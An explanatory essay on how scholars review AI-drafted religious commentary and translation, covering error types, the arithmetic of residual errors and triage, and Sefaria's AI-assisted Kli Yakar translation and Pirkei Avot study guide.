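# Human review of AI-generated commentary and what scholarly oversight can guarantee

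## What a scholar checks in machine-written commentary

In human review of AI-generated commentary, people who know a text check what a language model has written about it. Commentary here means any writing that explains or interprets a text, such as verse-by-verse notes, introductions and summaries. It also includes translation where the translator has to decide what an ambiguous line means. People have written commentary on religious, legal and historical works for centuries. Publishers and online libraries now use language models to draft some of it, and they often promise that scholars review the result.

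This arrangement is usually called human-in-the-loop review, a process in which a person can correct or reject machine output before or after publication. The definition is very loose because it only requires that a person be able to intervene. It covers both a scholar who checks every word against the Hebrew and an editor who was allowed to open the file but never did. To judge what a review is worth, a reader has to know what the reviewer was looking for and how much of the text they read.

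### How a model drafts a note

Given an instruction and a verse, a language model writes by repeatedly computing which word would probably come next and adding one. In Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI and religion, called a chatbot "just a correlation machine." Models have improved enormously since the chatbots in that article, but when a model drafts from memory, it still produces real and invented quotations by the same process. This matters to a reviewer because the two look alike on the page.

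The common remedy is retrieval, which means finding relevant passages for the model to write from. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for scientific papers. The software turns the question and every sentence in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It picks the twelve sentences whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's, adds key phrases from them to the question and searches again, collecting up to sixty sentences in all. The model then receives these sentences, each labelled with its paper and section, and is told to answer only from them and to cite them.

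The model, Mixtral, still referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 in a paper with four tables. Mixtral is a small open model and is old by now, so the study is a poor guide to today's error rates but a better one to what reviewers notice. With retrieval, the cited source usually exists, so the reviewer has to check whether the sentence follows from it. And if the search step didn't fetch a passage, nothing in the retrieved text shows the model that the passage exists.

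### Six things that look like errors, five of which are

It helps to sort faults by what a person has to do to find them. Suppose an old chronicle contains the line "The governor did not open the granary until the elders had asked him twice, and he took no payment." Later readers split into two schools, one taking the delay for prudence and the other for pride, and a medieval scholar named Oren wrote a commentary. This example and the drafts below are invented.

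| Fault | What the draft contains | What it takes to find |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | "As Oren wrote, 'A shut granary is a shut heart.'" Oren wrote no such thing. | A search of Oren's works |
| Real source that does not support the claim | "The governor feared a siege (Oren, on this line)." Oren's remark exists, but it is about the price of grain. | Opening Oren and reading him |
| Mistranslation | "The governor asked the elders twice." | The original language |
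| Omission | A summary that stops before the governor refuses payment | The original, open beside the draft |
| One school's reading given as the only one | "The delay shows the governor's pride." | Knowledge of the other school |
| Defensible reading that the reviewer dislikes | "Prefect" where the reviewer would have put "governor" | Knowledge of the acceptable range, and some restraint |

Invented quotations are the best-known fault. The journalist Hani Richter reports that Josh Fixler, a Houston rabbi, had a chatbot write a sermon in 2023 and found a quotation attributed to Maimonides that, as best he could tell, the chatbot had made up. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) cites a study of theological education that documented fabricated biblical citations, and the American court case Mata v. Avianca, which exposed fabricated legal authorities.

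Experts often miss invented citation details, although these are in principle the easiest faults to catch, since anyone with a search box and the right library can check them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, to write questions about their own papers and then think aloud as they read the model's answers. Without prompting, all ten caught places where the model had misunderstood the paper, but only one caught invented citation details. When the researchers then provided a checklist that explicitly covered such details, the number rose to eight according to the paper's table, or five according to the names in its text. The study had no comparison group, so some of that gain may come from looking twice. Scholars of scripture or law seem very likely to miss the same details, since they also read to see whether the argument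 is right and know (or think they know) what the footnotes contain.

A reviewer who only confirms that sources exist will miss every real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. These errors take longer to find than invented sources, because the reviewer has to open each source and read the cited page. Wikipedia's editors call this problem "failed verification", and researchers have measured how often it occurs there.

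To catch a mistranslation, a reviewer needs to know the original language. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four AI models translate 1,700 passages of the Pali Canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhism, and compared the results with three published human translations. In one verse, the daughters of Māra, the tempter, ask their father which man he is grieving over, and promise to tie that man up and bring him under their father's power. The man is the Buddha. In one machine translation, the daughters instead promise to tie up their father. The English is smooth, so a reader with no Pali and no other translation to hand would have no reason to suspect an error.

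Omissions are even harder to notice. They were the largest class of serious error in that study, with 52 of 169 cases, but 48 of the 52 came from a single model, xAI's Grok 4.3. Mishandled doctrinal terms and confusion over who did what were more common in the other three models, so omission may not be the main failing of machine drafts in general. Still, omissions are hard to see whichever model makes them. The scientists in the question-answering study often noticed that an answer had missed the main point, but they had written the papers themselves. One of them worried that someone who had not read the paper closely would never know that a whole section was missing.

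A scholar also checks for notes that present a disputed reading as settled. Every sentence in such a note may be accurate and every citation sound. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) examined AI answers on the Qur'an, hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and Islamic law, and found missing attributions and overconfident accounts of disputed legal opinions considerably more often than outright fabrication. Schwarting (2025), in *Navigating AI for Biblical Engagement*, argues that models learn mostly from Western Christian scholarship and so favour its readings. A reviewer trained in the favoured school is the least likely to object, because the note looks correct to them.

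The table includes the last row because reviewers do mark such things as errors, which takes hours and makes any error count unreliable. Metzger and colleagues used software to flag 1,203 translations that lay unusually far from the human ones. Their judges, a panel of AI models, found 865 of these defensible. One of the most extreme outliers had a monk "beg" where the published translators have him seek alms or go for alms, and it kept the whole sense of the verse. The test they used to grade the rest is also useful for commentary. An error is major if a reader relying on the draft alone would be materially misled, for instance about who acted or what the text denies. It is minor if a careful translator would fix it but the reader would still get the main meaning.

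### How much of the text anyone reads, and when

In full review, a qualified person checks every passage against its source. Sefaria, an online Jewish library, did this for its English version of the Kli Yakar, a Torah commentary, with one editor comparing every word to the source. Full review is limited by review capacity, the amount of text that the available people can check properly in the time they have, which runs out early in a large corpus.

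In sample review, a person or a model checks some passages, and the publisher judges the rest by the result. This estimates the quality of the whole text but removes few of its errors, since those in the unchecked passages remain.

Triage tries to direct limited human review to the passages most likely to contain errors. Metzger and colleagues, for example, turned the three human translations of each passage into vectors and took the average. They then measured how far the machine translation was from that average and divided by how far the human translations typically were from it. A score of 1 means the machine translation was about as far from the average as a typical human one. They sent every translation scoring above 1.5 to the judges, and the score predicted major errors rather well. The judges found them in 8% of translations scoring between 1.5 and 2, 14% of those between 2 and 3,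 and 52% of those above 3.

The weak point of any triage is that errors can remain in the items nobody reads. One of the three researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 translations from below the threshold and found 3 major errors, a rate of 1.5%. The four models produced 6,800 translations, of which 5,597 fell below the threshold, so that rate implies about 84 major errors among them. The judges found 169 major errors in the flagged translations, so roughly a third of the total may have been in the unflagged ones. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three errors (the 95% interval for the 84 runs from about 28 to about 240) and the 200 translations were not drawn in proportion to the whole. The method also requires several existing human translations, which a publisher drafting the first English version of a text does not have.

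When to review the commentary is a separate choice. Schwarting divides AI tools for Bible study into search tools, chatbots, and products that serve text a model wrote in advance. A scholar can review only the pre-written text before readers see it. A chatbot composes its answer when the reader asks, so the most a scholar can do is test it beforehand or read the logs later. Developers of pre-written commentary can also correct entries by hand after release with little effort. But somebody has to notice the error, and the readers who see it first are often those who can't read Pali or Hebrew and don't have a copy of Oren.

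### Four things a publisher might be promising

"Reviewed by scholars" could be a promise that a review took place. A publisher can prove this with a record of who read which passages against which edition, and the promise is kept even if the reviewer missed every error.

Scholarly review could mean that a named person is responsible for the text. Readers then have someone to write to, and the reviewer has a reputation to lose, so they probably read more carefully. Readers still can't tell from this how many errors the text contains.

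A promise that errors fall below a stated rate is much more demanding. The publisher has to define an error, have someone competent check a random sample, and publish the count. The error rate depends a lot on the definition. The judges found errors in 28% of the flagged Pali translations, but only 22% if leaving a traditional abbreviation unexpanded doesn't count as an error.

Where a tradition has argued over a verse for centuries, a good reviewer can certify that a reading is defensible and that the note mentions the others, but not that the reading is right. Some readers will still take the phrase to mean that it is. Metzger and colleagues likewise treat their three human translators as marking out a range of acceptable renderings, and don't take any one of them as the correct answer.

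### The arithmetic of what remains

The promise about error rates has a simple formula behind it. Let *e* be the share of passages in the draft that contain an error, and let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. Then

residual error = *e*(1 − *d*)

With *e* = 2% and *d* = 90%, a draft of 10,000 passages has 200 wrong ones. The reviewer finds 180, and 20 remain, assuming the reviewer fixes every error found and introduces no new ones.

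The formula also assumes that the reviewer reads everything. If only a share *r* of the errors is in the passages read, it becomes *e*(1 − *rd*). If the reviewer reads a random tenth of the text, *r* = 0.1 and 182 of the 200 errors remain. If the reviewer reads only passages flagged by a triage that captures two-thirds of the errors, roughly the share the Pali figures suggest, 80 remain.

If a second reviewer also finds 90%, and their misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, they will find 18 of the 20 errors the first reviewer missed and leave 2. But two scholars who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some are hard to spot for everyone with their training.

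Suppose a machine-written commentary contains 200 errors, of which 150 are mistranslations and 50 are invented citations. A philologist reviews it and finds 95% of the mistranslations but only 10% of the invented citations. About 52 errors remain, so the overall detection rate is 74%. If a second philologist with the same skills independently caught 74% of the remaining errors, about 14 would be left. The real number is about 41, nearly all of them invented citations, because the second philologist also misses 90% of those. If the first philologist instead worked alone with a checklist that raised detection of invented citations to one half, about 33 errors would remain, fewer than two philologists leave without the checklist.

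So *d* is not a single number, and this is also true for machine reviewers. Metzger and colleagues compared their panel of model judges with their own Pali reader on 300 translations. The reader had marked 15 major and 58 minor errors. The panel flagged all 15 major errors, though it labeled five of them minor, but only 22 of the 58 minor ones. A publisher could truthfully say that the panel found every major error or that it missed about half of all errors. However, the sample included only 15 major errors, and the comparison relied on one person's judgment.

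### How reliable the drafts are now

The most current figures for *e* measure something slightly different, namely how often a model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall across fields that include law and the humanities, with 3,000 open-answer questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Rates vary widely between models. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since succeeded by a newer version, and 92% for the model before it, on an earlier set of questions.

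Gemini 4 Carbon has an 11% hallucination rate, which is easily misread as the share of its answers that are false, and a net score of 54 on the test. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the two figures together imply that about 59% of its answers were right, 5% were wrong, and the remaining 37% or so were partial or missing. This is a good profile for an editor because gaps in a draft are visible, while somebody has to disprove a confident guess.

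The term "hallucination rate" covers quite different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2%, and then changed it again. Readers can learn almost nothing from a hallucination rate unless the publisher says what it is a percentage of.

Models are clearly improving. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported the test's first results in November 2025, the most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, got 39% of the questions right and had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The best accuracy is now 68%, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Part of the old problem was that, as Artificial Analysis (2025) explained, grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question.

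None of these results measures *e* for commentary. The test measures recall of facts from memory, whereas a publisher would normally give the model the text and some sources, which should reduce invented facts but may do little to prevent a one-sided reading. The Pali study comes closer. Its judges found nine major errors in GPT-5.5's translations of 1,700 passages, a rate of 0.5%, and 116 in Grok 4.3's, about 7%. These are minimums because no one fully checked the unflagged translations. The study also used spring 2026 models that translated isolated passages with their reasoning turned off or down, so a current model given the whole discourse would probably do better. The 2% in the worked example is at least plausible.

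There is much less evidence on *d*. Few studies have directly tested scholars reviewing AI-written commentary, and qualified reviewers are hard to recruit even for research. Metzger and colleagues could not assemble a panel of people expert in both Pali and English translation, so one of them did the checking. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey of studies evaluating machine-generated text, in which only 28% of the studies had used domain experts. The better measurements of what reviewers catch come from related tasks, such as dating inscriptions and reading medical images, where someone knows the right answer and can count the misses.

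## Sefaria's Kli Yakar, where one editor compared every word

In February 2026 Sefaria released an English translation of the Kli Yakar, a Torah commentary that Rabbi Shlomo Ephraim of Luntschitz first published in 1602. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 drafted the translation. Francis Nataf, a rabbi who works as Sefaria's translation and research specialist, then spent six months comparing every word with the Hebrew. Sefaria (2026) interviewed him at length about the work. The interview describes full review under about the best conditions a publisher could hope for, but nearly all the evidence on how well it worked comes from Nataf himself.

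Luntschitz was a celebrated preacher who became chief rabbi of Prague. He reads the Torah closely and, according to a Sefaria newsletter, draws on the Talmud, Midrash (early rabbinic interpretation of scripture) and older commentators such as Rashi. His arguments often depend on the exact wording of a verse, which makes them hard to translate.

A short English extract in Posen Library's *Keli yakar (Precious Ornament)* shows the difficulty. To explain why Genesis speaks of trees "producing fruit for its kind", Luntschitz cites four Hebrew words from Deuteronomy that literally read "for the man tree of the field." Many English Bibles translate those words as a question, asking whether trees are people, that an army should besiege them. Luntschitz's argument needs them to be a statement that the tree of the field is in some way human. A translator who uses the familiar English of the verse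 has good authority for every word, but the argument no longer makes sense. A model trained on thousands of copies of the familiar version could easily make this mistake, and an editor would have to follow the argument in Hebrew to notice.

Sefaria calls its edition the first complete English translation. That may be right, but ArtScroll, a large Orthodox publisher, has also been bringing out an annotated English Kli Yakar one volume at a time. Judaica4Kids' *Kli Yakar Shemos Volume 1* dates the first Exodus volume to January 2025. Pomeranz Books lists a second Genesis volume, and Eichlers' *Kli Yakar Vayikra* covers Leviticus and lets customers sign up for each volume as it appears. These listings don't show whether ArtScroll had finished the set by February 2026.

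The ArtScroll volumes are useful for checking Sefaria's text, whichever came first, because places where two separately prepared versions disagree are good places to look for errors. The comparison would be loose, though, because ArtScroll's version adds material. Seforim Deals' *Artscroll Kli Yakar Devarim* describes an "elucidation" that adds explanation and context, and the Deuteronomy volume alone is 724 pages.

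### Two years of trials

Sefaria's staff had been trying models on various texts since 2023. Nataf was not keen at first. He thought the early drafts were horrible and says editing one would have taken him as long as translating from scratch. He puts their accuracy at maybe 80%. When the team tried Claude 3.7 on the Kli Yakar, he put the accuracy at around 98%, which persuaded him to go ahead.

A rough calculation shows why a draft can go from useless to useful when its accuracy rises from 80% to 98%. If the figures refer to words and errors fall at random, the chance that every word in a 15-word sentence is right at 80% is 0.8 to the 15th power, or about 3.5%. Nearly every sentence needs repair, and the editor might as well start again. At 98%, about 74% of sentences need no changes. Real errors cluster, so the true shares of error-free sentences would be higher in both cases.

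The trials went badly on the Mishnah Berurah, a commentary on the Shulchan Arukh, the standard code of Jewish law. The commentary constantly refers to other legal works, and Nataf says the model did worse the more such references a text had. It also did poorly with esoteric writing and Aramaic. Nataf expects some Hasidic texts to be difficult too, because they jump between topics, whereas Luntschitz tends to stay with one idea.

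Nataf's other rule of thumb is that a model does better when the works a text refers to are well known. This would explain why he lists Aramaic among the failures but calls the Gemara, the largely Aramaic part of the Talmud, fairly accessible to AI. The Talmud, unlike obscure Aramaic works, has been translated and discussed at enormous length, so a model's training data probably includes most of its passages in other languages.

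Claude 3.7 came out in 2025 and is several generations old, so the list of texts that models can't handle is surely shorter now. The rule of thumb may last longer, and it makes review harder, because the texts that models handle worst are likely to be those few people have studied, which also have the fewest qualified reviewers.

### What the editor corrected

Nataf's first job was to find inaccurate passages and retranslate them, usually in small pieces. He names Hebrew wordplay and gematria, the interpretation of words by their numerical value, as the draft's two main weaknesses. With wordplay, the model would catch one or two senses of a word and miss another, often an echo of a biblical or rabbinic phrase. It also mishandled some of the more complicated uses of gematria.

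In gematria each Hebrew letter stands for a number, and a commentator links two words whose letters add up to the same total. A well-known example connects the ladder in Jacob's dream with Mount Sinai. The letters of *sulam* (ladder) are worth 60, 30 and 40, and those of *Sinai* are worth 60, 10, 50 and 10, so both words total 130. An English translation loses this link unless the translator supplies the Hebrew words and the sum. Once a reader notices the gematria, the arithmetic is easy to check. A missed allusion is harder to catch, because the English is fluent and accurate without it, and only someone who recognizes the Hebrew phrase will notice the omission.

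The other weakness was inconsistent style. The model processed the text in separate pieces, with no memory of the earlier ones, so its approach changed from paragraph to paragraph. Nataf evened this out within reason, although it was not his main task.

He is fairly relaxed about invented text, which he thinks someone who knows the field and has a solid AI assistant can easily catch. This seems right for translation, where a word-by-word comparison immediately exposes an English sentence with no Hebrew counterpart. It would be a mistake to assume the same of machine-written notes, which have no original to compare against. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that experts reading about their own papers mostly overlooked made-up citation details.

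### Six months instead of eighteen

eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means for Torah* reports that a person would have needed 18 months to translate the Kli Yakar, and that Sefaria took a third of that time. The saving of about 67% sits inside the range of 50 to 75% that Nataf has heard from others in the field. Michael Kellman, Sefaria's chief product officer, called it "a really significant cost improvement," but the article gives no amounts. The 18 months is an estimate for a job that nobody at Sefaria did, so the saving is an estimate as well.

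The comparison also leaves out the time spent on trials. If one person had worked on them full-time for two years, the first book would have taken 30 months, a year longer than doing it by hand. Each later book of the same size would save 12 months, so the second book would make up the difference. The trials presumably took much less time than that, because the team was testing many texts and had other work.

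Nataf got through about five printed pages a day, judging by the length of two Hebrew editions. The estimate uses pages because Brand notes that word counts for classic Hebrew books are hard to find, and the tables in Brand's *Word Counts of Classical Jewish Works* do not include the Kli Yakar. Reading Length's *Sefer Keli yaḳar* lists 611 pages for an edition printed in Jerusalem in 1987, and the site lists 695 for one printed in Bnei Brak in 1984. Six months has about 130 working days, fewer with holidays. A translator taking 18 months would manage a little under two pages a day.

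The same site's figures of 152,750 and 173,750 words for the two editions are estimates based on an assumed 250 words per page. At that density, Nataf checked about 1,250 Hebrew words a day, or about 2,500 if the pages are twice as dense. Sefaria could count the words in minutes by running a short script over its own files, much as Brand did for other works.

Five pages in an eight-hour day would allow about an hour and a half for each page, or less if Nataf had other duties. That is enough time to look up a verse or a Talmud passage when something seems off. Better models can speed up this work only to a point. A cleaner draft needs less retranslating, but comparing every word takes about as long whether the draft is 98% or 99.9% right. How Nataf's six months were divided is unknown, but if comparison took four of them, even a flawless draft would still need four months of review.

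### Why this job suited review

Nataf had the Hebrew in front of him for every sentence, so he only had to judge whether the English conveyed its meaning. The text suited the model, so errors were sparse enough to fix one at a time. He could also have translated the book himself, which probably helped him catch errors more than anything else did. A reviewer with weaker Hebrew would have had to rely on the draft to understand the source, and would then have thought the two agreed even where the draft was wrong.

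The editor's name is on the edition, and he says he is happy to have it there. Sefaria also marks the translation with a symbol for AI involvement and invites readers to send corrections. Anyone who thinks a line is wrong knows who is responsible for it, which gives the editor a personal reason to spend extra time getting it right. Some translators would still object to a machine writing the first draft, however good the editing.

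The case gets weaker if any of these conditions changes. A reviewer checking a machine-written note on the same verse would have no single page to compare it with. If the note said that Rashi disagrees with another commentator, the reviewer would have to read both and then consider who else had been left out, and would be very unlikely to manage five pages a day.

The job lacked a second scholar, which good human translations often have. In Jewish Journal's *The New Koren Tanakh*, Rabbi Weinreb, who helped translate that Hebrew Bible into English, explains that every translator sent a first draft to two scholars for critique. Readers with literary backgrounds then worked on the language. So at least three people, counting the translator, had considered each passage. Sefaria says the Kli Yakar editing was "led by" Nataf, so others may have helped, but it names nobody else. Because a model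 produced the translation and one editor checked it, fewer people read the Hebrew closely.

### What 98% leaves open

Nataf calls the finished translation extremely accurate and better than the vast majority of translations. He may well be right, since he started as a sceptic, read the whole translation, and openly describes what the model did badly. But he also edited the edition and works for its publisher, and every accuracy figure in circulation is his. No outside scholar appears to have published a review of the edition or a second count of its errors. The Jewish Chronicle's *The AI librarian that can help with our Jewish learning* reports only one thing about the translation, that an editor refined what the AI produced.

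The 98% figure is also imprecise. Nataf does not specify whether it refers to words, sentences or passages, and he seems to have based it on an impression from the trial, before the six months of editing. Sefaria could replace it with a count of his changes by comparing the saved draft with the published text, although someone would still have to separate corrections of meaning from polishing.

Even an exact count of corrections would omit the errors the editor missed. In the earlier formula, the count gives *e* × *d*, the error rate times the detection rate, but a reader of the finished book wants to know *e*(1 − *d*), the rate of errors that remain. Suppose Nataf corrected exactly 2% of the words. If he caught 95% of the errors, the draft was about 2.1% wrong and about 0.1% of the words are still wrong. If he caught 80%, the draft was 2.5% wrong and 0.5% of the words are still wrong, or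 some 760 to 870 words by Reading Length's guesses. Both cases would look the same to Nataf, and in either he could truthfully report that he fixed every error he saw.

*d* gives some reason to worry even when the editor is excellent. At 1,250 words a day, a 2% error rate means 25 wrong words. If a typical error affects three words, that is about eight errors a day, or one for each hour of work. Reading attentively for six months is tiring when mistakes turn up only about once an hour.

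### How a second reader could measure the misses

A publisher can estimate *d* without knowing the right answers, provided two people read the same draft separately. Say the first reader finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second reader has caught 40 of the first reader's 60, or two-thirds. If the second reader catches two-thirds of all errors, then the 50 they found must be two-thirds of the total, and the total is 75. The shortcut is

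60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together, the readers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so about 5 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Here the usual 95% margin runs from no missed errors to about 11.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, or at least that the errors one reader finds hard are no harder than average for the other. This is almost certainly false for two scholars with the same training, and it makes the estimate too low. Suppose the draft also contains 100 missed allusions that neither reader recognizes. The lists still have 60 and 50 entries with 40 in common, so the formula still gives 75.

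Errors that readers catch only some of the time cause a similar problem. Suppose a draft contains 60 plain mistranslations and misses 60 pieces of wordplay, and each reader finds 90% of the mistranslations and 10% of the missed wordplay. The figures below are what the readers would find on average.

| Kind of error | Present | Found by each reader | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
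| Mistranslations | 60 | 54 | 48.6 | 60 |
| Missed wordplay | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Both kinds in one count | 120 | 60 | 49.2 | 73 |

The two readers find about 71 errors between them. The combined estimate suggests that 2 are left, but 49 remain, nearly all of them missed wordplay. The estimate is too low because the readers agree so often on the mistranslations, which makes them look far more thorough than they are.

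Estimating each kind separately fixes this in theory, as the first two rows show. In practice, the overlap for wordplay is too small to use. Two readers who each find six cases will usually have one in common or none. With one in common, the formula gives 36, and with none it is undefined. From either result, the publisher could at least tell that the readers are missing most of what is there. A better choice of readers would help more. For the Kli Yakar, one might be a Hebrew philologist and the other someone who has taught Midrash for years and recognizes allusions to it.

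The readers must also work independently. If the second sees the first one's marks, their findings overlap more and the estimate of missed errors comes out too low. If one checks the grammar and the other the quotations, their findings overlap less and the estimate comes out too high.

Sefaria could still run this test if it has kept Claude's draft. Nataf's corrections to the draft would be the first list. To make the second, another scholar would mark errors in a random tenth of the draft, about 65 pages, without looking at the published version. This would take 13 days at Nataf's pace. Somebody would then match the two lists and discard differences of taste. The second scholar could afterwards read the same pages in the published edition, and the number of errors found there would be the minimum number that remain in the edition.

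Thirteen days is short compared with six months, but spending six months on every untranslated book would be much harder. Sefaria's library has 383 million words, and one editor working at Nataf's pace would need between 6 and 12 years to check 1% of that, depending on how many words were on his pages. eJewishPhilanthropy's *With $1 million from Share Fund, Sefaria taps Zohar Atkins to lead* describes a new $25 million campaign whose aims include using AI to translate more texts. Sefaria is also investing in what it calls automated checkers, in which one AI program translates, a second flags likely inaccuracies, and a person edits the flagged passages. Its library assistant already translates passages on request when the library has no English for them, so readers see the translation before an editor could check it.

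## Sefaria's study guides, where a model helps choose what scholars read closely

Before the Kli Yakar appeared, Sefaria had published thousands of short AI-written study aids. Its descriptions of how staff reviewed them are much vaguer than its account of Nataf's six months. For one project, a guide to the rabbinic sayings in Pirkei Avot, a second AI model scored the drafts and staff read the low-scoring ones most closely. The finished text therefore depends partly on how well the second model detects errors.

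### A thousand topic pages

A topic page gathers passages from across the library on a subject such as fire or Adam, so readers can find them without knowing which books to open. About 1,000 of Sefaria's 5,000 topic pages contain AI-written text. Sefaria says its learning team first assembled 150 pages by hand and explained its choices to the engineers. The engineers turned the team's criteria into prompts and supplied hundreds of examples of good pages. The software then picked passages for each new page and wrote a heading and a short introduction for each passage.

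In eJewishPhilanthropy's *Moses set the table*, Sara Wolkenfeld, Sefaria's chief learning officer, says the introductions give context such as a passage's genre and period. Even a date can be hard to mark right or wrong. Wolkenfeld's article calls Pirkei Avot a first-century text, while the English version of Sefaria's AI page dates it to the third century and the Hebrew version to the second. Historians usually date the Mishnah, the law code that contains Pirkei Avot, to around the year 200. A reviewer would probably accept the second or third century and question the first.

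Sefaria's account of the review has changed over time. The original announcement says that AI wrote 14,000 introductions, that staff edited them, and that people wrote 10% of the set. One version of Sefaria's AI page says that staff "reviewed and edited" 14,000 of the 15,500 introductions. People most likely wrote the other 1,500, so the page's wording doesn't mean that any AI introductions were published unread. By late October 2026 the page had dropped both numbers and said only that the team had reviewed the pages.

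An editor can approve every introduction on a page and still miss a bad choice of passages. The older wording mentions review of the headings and introductions but not of the selection. If a page about fire has twelve well-introduced passages but lacks the one most teachers would start with, nothing on the page is wrong, and the editor has to remember the missing passage to notice the gap. The newer wording covers whole pages and may include this check.

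### How the Pirkei Avot guide works

The team gave Google's Gemini each mishnah, a short section of the text, along with the commentaries on it. They prompted it for questions that the commentators debate and a summary of each answer. The team then gave Gemini's output and the commentaries to Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model. Claude gave each summary two scores from 1 to 10, one for relevance (whether it answers the question) and one for accuracy (whether it matches the commentary). Staff did another review of anything that scored five or below. In an early description, Sefaria mentions only the accuracy score.

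The opening mishnah includes the instruction to "make a fence around the Torah." Suppose the question is what the fence is for, and a commentator answers that extra rules keep people from breaking a law by accident. A summary in which the fence keeps outsiders away should score low for accuracy, while an accurate summary of the same commentator's remarks about Joshua should score low for relevance.

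Neither scale measures what Gemini left out. If three commentators disagree and Gemini summarises only two of them, both summaries can earn a 10. Gemini may also miss an entire debate, which leaves Claude with nothing to score. These omissions matter a lot because, as Wolkenfeld told The Jewish Chronicle, the guide is meant less to give answers than to help people think about which questions to pursue.

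The cut-off of five works only if the model uses the lower half of the scale. A lenient model that gives nearly everything a seven or above would flag few summaries, and staff might take this as a sign that the drafts are good. Sefaria does not report how many summaries scored five or below, or whether a low score on one scale was enough to trigger the extra review.

Readers can do some checking themselves. Sefaria's *How to Use the Pirkei Avot Learning Guide* explains that clicking a summarised answer opens the commentary it came from. That helps if the reader knows Hebrew or the library has an English translation of that commentary.

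### What "some level of review" leaves unsaid

Sefaria says that all of the guide's content received "some level of human review", whatever its score. That phrase doesn't specify who the reviewers were, whether they opened the commentary, or how often they changed anything. The editors of the topic pages gave "some level of review" too.

Sefaria could describe either a quick read or a slower check against the source as some level of review. One person spending a minute on each of 14,000 introductions could fix the style and catch obvious blunders, and would finish in about six working weeks. At ten minutes each, with the source passage open, the same job would take about fourteen months.

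Posen Library, another online collection of Jewish texts, says its staff have "reviewed, edited, and approved" all of its AI-drafted summaries and discussion questions. "Approved" adds that someone decided each text was fit to publish, but readers still can't tell from this wording whether that person compared the summary with the original.

Sefaria's labels compress all this into two symbols. In January 2026 Sefaria still used one icon for everything. On the late October version of its AI page, an outlined star marks AI-assisted content that has had human review, and a filled star marks fully AI-generated content that has not. (The difference can matter legally, since under the EU AI Act human review can remove a duty to label.)

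The filled star means that nobody checked the text, which makes it more informative than the outlined star. Sefaria's definition of the outlined star covers both Nataf's edition of the Kli Yakar and an introduction that an editor skimmed for a minute. On topic pages, the symbol applies to the whole page. Sefaria's *Topics Tutorial* explains that it means AI generated some of the text there, so a reader can't tell an AI introduction from one a scholar wrote. A separate symbol for text that someone had compared with its source would help more than rewording the definitions of the current two.

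### What triage saves and what it misses

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a guide has 1,000 summaries, 100 of them wrong. A model judge flags 170 for close review, and 80 of those are wrong. Scholars catch 90% of the errors in the summaries they review closely, with the commentary open, and 30% of the errors in the other 830, which they review lightly.

Close review finds 72 of the 80 flagged errors and leaves 8. Light review finds 6 of the other 20 and leaves 14, so 22 errors remain.

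| Plan | Close readings | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Light review of everything | 0 | 70 |
| Close review of 170 chosen at random, light review of the rest | 170 | about 60 |
| Close review of the 170 flagged, light review of the rest | 170 | 22 |
| Close review of everything | 1,000 | 10 |

Reading everything closely takes almost six times as many close readings as triage and removes 12 more errors. That is about one error for every 69 extra readings, compared with one for every two or three readings of the flagged summaries. Leaving those 12 errors in a guide to ethical sayings seems acceptable given the time saved, but it would be harder to defend in a text that people consult about what they may eat.

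The result depends mostly on the share of errors that the model flags. Call that share *f*. With the same detection rates for close and light review, the errors left are

100 × [1 − 0.9*f* − 0.3(1 − *f*)]

At *f* = 0.8, 22 errors remain. Every ten errors that the model fails to flag add six to the total, because light review catches three of them where close review would have caught nine. If the model flags only half of the errors, 40 remain. Staff may also review a summary less carefully once they know it scored a 9. If light review then catches only 10% of the unflagged errors, 26 remain at *f* = 0.8 instead of 22.

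A publisher who looked only at its own corrections would overrate the model. In the example, staff correct 78 errors, 72 of which the model had flagged. The model appears to have found 92% of the errors, rather than the actual 80%, because light review misses most of the errors it didn't flag. Staff can test for this by closely reading a random sample of the unflagged summaries. In this case, a sample of 100 would turn up about two errors, enough to suggest that a couple of dozen exist but not to give a precise number.

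### How well model judges agree with experts

Sefaria has not published an estimate of *f* for Claude Opus 3. Studies of other model judges give a rough idea of what to expect, but their results vary widely with the kind of judgment.

Some results are very good. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared models with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two raters who each pass 90% of summaries would agree on 82% by chance, so if they actually agree on 92%, their kappa is only (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The best models scored between 0.78 and 0.82, and the human average was 0.80.

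*BriefMe* (2025) had a model and legal experts grade arguments written to complete legal briefs, from 1 (ineffective) to 5 (exemplary). One of the paper's authors, who had a relevant background, then scored their ratings. On this task, the model's ratings received 4.9 and the experts' received between 3.1 and 4.3. The study was small and relied on the judgment of one member of the team that built the model judge, but it suggests that a model can grade interpretive writing in a way that a qualified reader finds persuasive.

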